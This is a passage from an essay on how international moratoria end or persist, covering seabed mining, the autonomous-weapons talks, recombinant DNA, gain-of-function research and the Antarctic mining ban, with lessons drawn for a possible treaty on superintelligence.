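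The deadline passed in July 2023 without any rules. The council set a new target of 2025 and missed that too. The drafters had meant the clause to provide a default if governments failed to agree, but lawyers and governments disagreed about what that default was. Some read the clause as an obligation to approve an application, while others thought the council could consider one and turn it down. Members said they would decide how to handle an application if one came.

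The request, made under a clause meant to speed up mining, drew more governments' attention and helped to organise the opposition. By mid-2025, nearly 40 governments had publicly supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause.

The Metals Company had planned to apply to the International Seabed Authority in June 2025. But in April President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, and the company applied to the United States instead. The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and relies on its own 1980 law. The authority's secretary-general objected, as did China and other governments. In January 2026 the US agency in charge of permits sped up the process further by letting companies apply for exploration and mining together.

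Norway could hunt whales despite the moratorium because it had objected under the commission's own rules. The Metals Company found a government that had never accepted the authority's rules. A superintelligence developer facing a slow international council could likewise look for a country outside the treaty, and would have far more money to offer it.

### Autonomous weapons

Consensus rules can also stop a restriction from ever beginning. Since 2014, governments have used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The convention decides by consensus, so in practice any one of its 128 members can block a decision. In September 2026, more than 70 states said they were ready to negotiate a binding agreement, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*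 (2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of the year.

The members met in Geneva in November for a review conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed text was weakened. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all its main parts were in square brackets, marking disputed wording. On Friday and into the night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and then the promise that the result would be binding. Around two in the morning Russia was still objecting to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

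Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but other reports describe the same outcome. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also says that countries agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. Accounts differ somewhat on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia, while Løvold and several campaign groups blame the United States as well.

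A lower threshold might not have been enough. Seventy states are 55% of the membership, enough for a simple majority, but a two-thirds majority would take 86. To reach two thirds, supporters would have needed abstentions or votes from countries that hadn't signed the September statements.

They could also negotiate elsewhere, as a group of governments did in the 1990s after the same convention failed to ban landmines. Their ban opened for signature in 1997, and most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Løvold thinks supporters of rules on AI weapons will now have to do something similar. A landmine treaty can still save lives in the countries that sign it, because they stop laying mines and clear the old ones, but a superintelligence treaty would do little without the United States and China.

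### Two pauses that ended

Biologists have twice paused work in their own field, or had it paused for them, and then resumed it. In July 1974 Berg and other prominent scientists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, because they feared accidentally making new pathogens. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. After three and a half days they agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment matched the estimated danger, but that the riskiest experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into official guidelines in 1976.

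The pause lasted about seven months and had a date for a decision, a small group to make it, and a middle option between stopping and carrying on. But most of the people who judged the risk wanted to do the research, and they left out ethics and biological weapons.

In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted the more hazardous kinds of recombinant DNA research within its borders. It appointed a panel of residents from outside the field, who had less at stake than the researchers. After months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards, and the city council agreed in February 1977. Ordinary citizens can therefore end a pause as well as start one, at least when they have a narrow question, plenty of time with experts, and a council ready to act on their answer.

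The second pause was on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more transmissible or more dangerous to study them. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS while advisers weighed the risks and benefits. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a new procedure for a panel to review risky projects before they were funded. Critics still thought the research too dangerous, but the government could lift the pause without their agreement.

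In May 2025 President Trump paused funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again, after years of argument about whether such work had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2017 decision to resume funding was reversible, but a decision to build superintelligence might not be.

### The Antarctic mining ban

Of these moratoria, the Antarctic mining ban has the most detailed exit rule. In 1988 governments finished a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls, but Australia and France refused to ratify it, and it could not take effect without them. Three years later the same group of countries signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

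Many people believe that this ban expires in 2048. In fact only the procedure for changing it becomes easier:

- Until 2048, any change needs the unanimous agreement of the consultative parties, the states that vote on Antarctic affairs.
- From 2048, any consultative party can call a review conference. A change then needs a majority of all parties, including three quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991, which is 20 of them.
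- The change takes effect only after three quarters of the current consultative parties ratify it, including every one of those 26.
- The ban on mining stays until a binding system for regulating mining is in force.
- If an agreed change hasn't taken effect within three years, any party can announce that it is leaving, and is free two years later.

Each of the 26 therefore keeps a veto, but using it to block a change most others want could end the whole agreement. The United States had refused to sign without some way out.

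Nobody can yet say how well these rules work, because nobody has used them. No company has found a deposit under Antarctica's ice that would be profitable to mine, so governments have had little reason to test the rules.

### What separates the pauses that ended from those that lasted

The two pauses that ended had few veto players, meaning parties whose agreement was needed to end them. One government could restart gain-of-function funding, and a single conference and one funding agency dealt with recombinant DNA. Lifting the whaling moratorium requires the agreement of three quarters of 89 governments, and lifting the Antarctic ban requires that of all 26. This pattern fits the theory of veto players, but the theory doesn't explain the pause on genome editing, which persisted without any formal veto because nobody had the authority to end it.

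Choosing a body to settle the question seems to matter less than what happens after it answers. The whaling commission had excellent scientists who unanimously answered the question it gave them, but their answer had no legal effect until governments voted. The Cambridge panel was also only advisory, but the city council wanted an answer it could use. A treaty on superintelligence that asked scientists to certify safety and left the rest to a political vote would be closer to the whaling model.

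None of these forums has lifted its ban because of commercial pressure. Where that pressure was strong enough, companies and governments went around the forum, as with whaling and seabed mining. Military pressure kept restrictions on autonomous weapons from starting. The outcomes may depend more on who loses by waiting. The biologists who gave up experiments in 1974 were delaying their own research, so they had a strong reason to settle the matter quickly, whereas most members of the whaling commission lose nothing if the moratorium continues for another 40 years.

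People's reasons for a pause probably matter at least as much as its rules. The arguments over recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research were mainly about danger, and better containment or review could answer many of them. Much of the opposition to whaling and embryo editing is about whether anyone should do them at all, and even a perfect method for counting whales would not persuade someone who thinks killing them is wrong.

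These seven cases can't show which factor determined the outcome, because there are so few of them and the factors occur together. Both pauses that ended were mostly American, technical and short, with few people in charge. The cases are also a poor sample because they are famous. A pause that ended quietly after a year leaves historians little to study, and nobody can list all the pauses that people considered but never began.

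Superintelligence differs from all of these cases in two ways, with opposite implications. Far more people would feel the loss from waiting than with whaling, which could push governments to lift a ban that would otherwise have lasted for generations. But defection would be much more serious. Norway's whalers have killed thousands of minke whales without making the moratorium pointless elsewhere, and He Jiankui's experiment affected three children. If one country left a ban on superintelligence and succeeded in building it, the others might no longer be able to decide whether it should be built.
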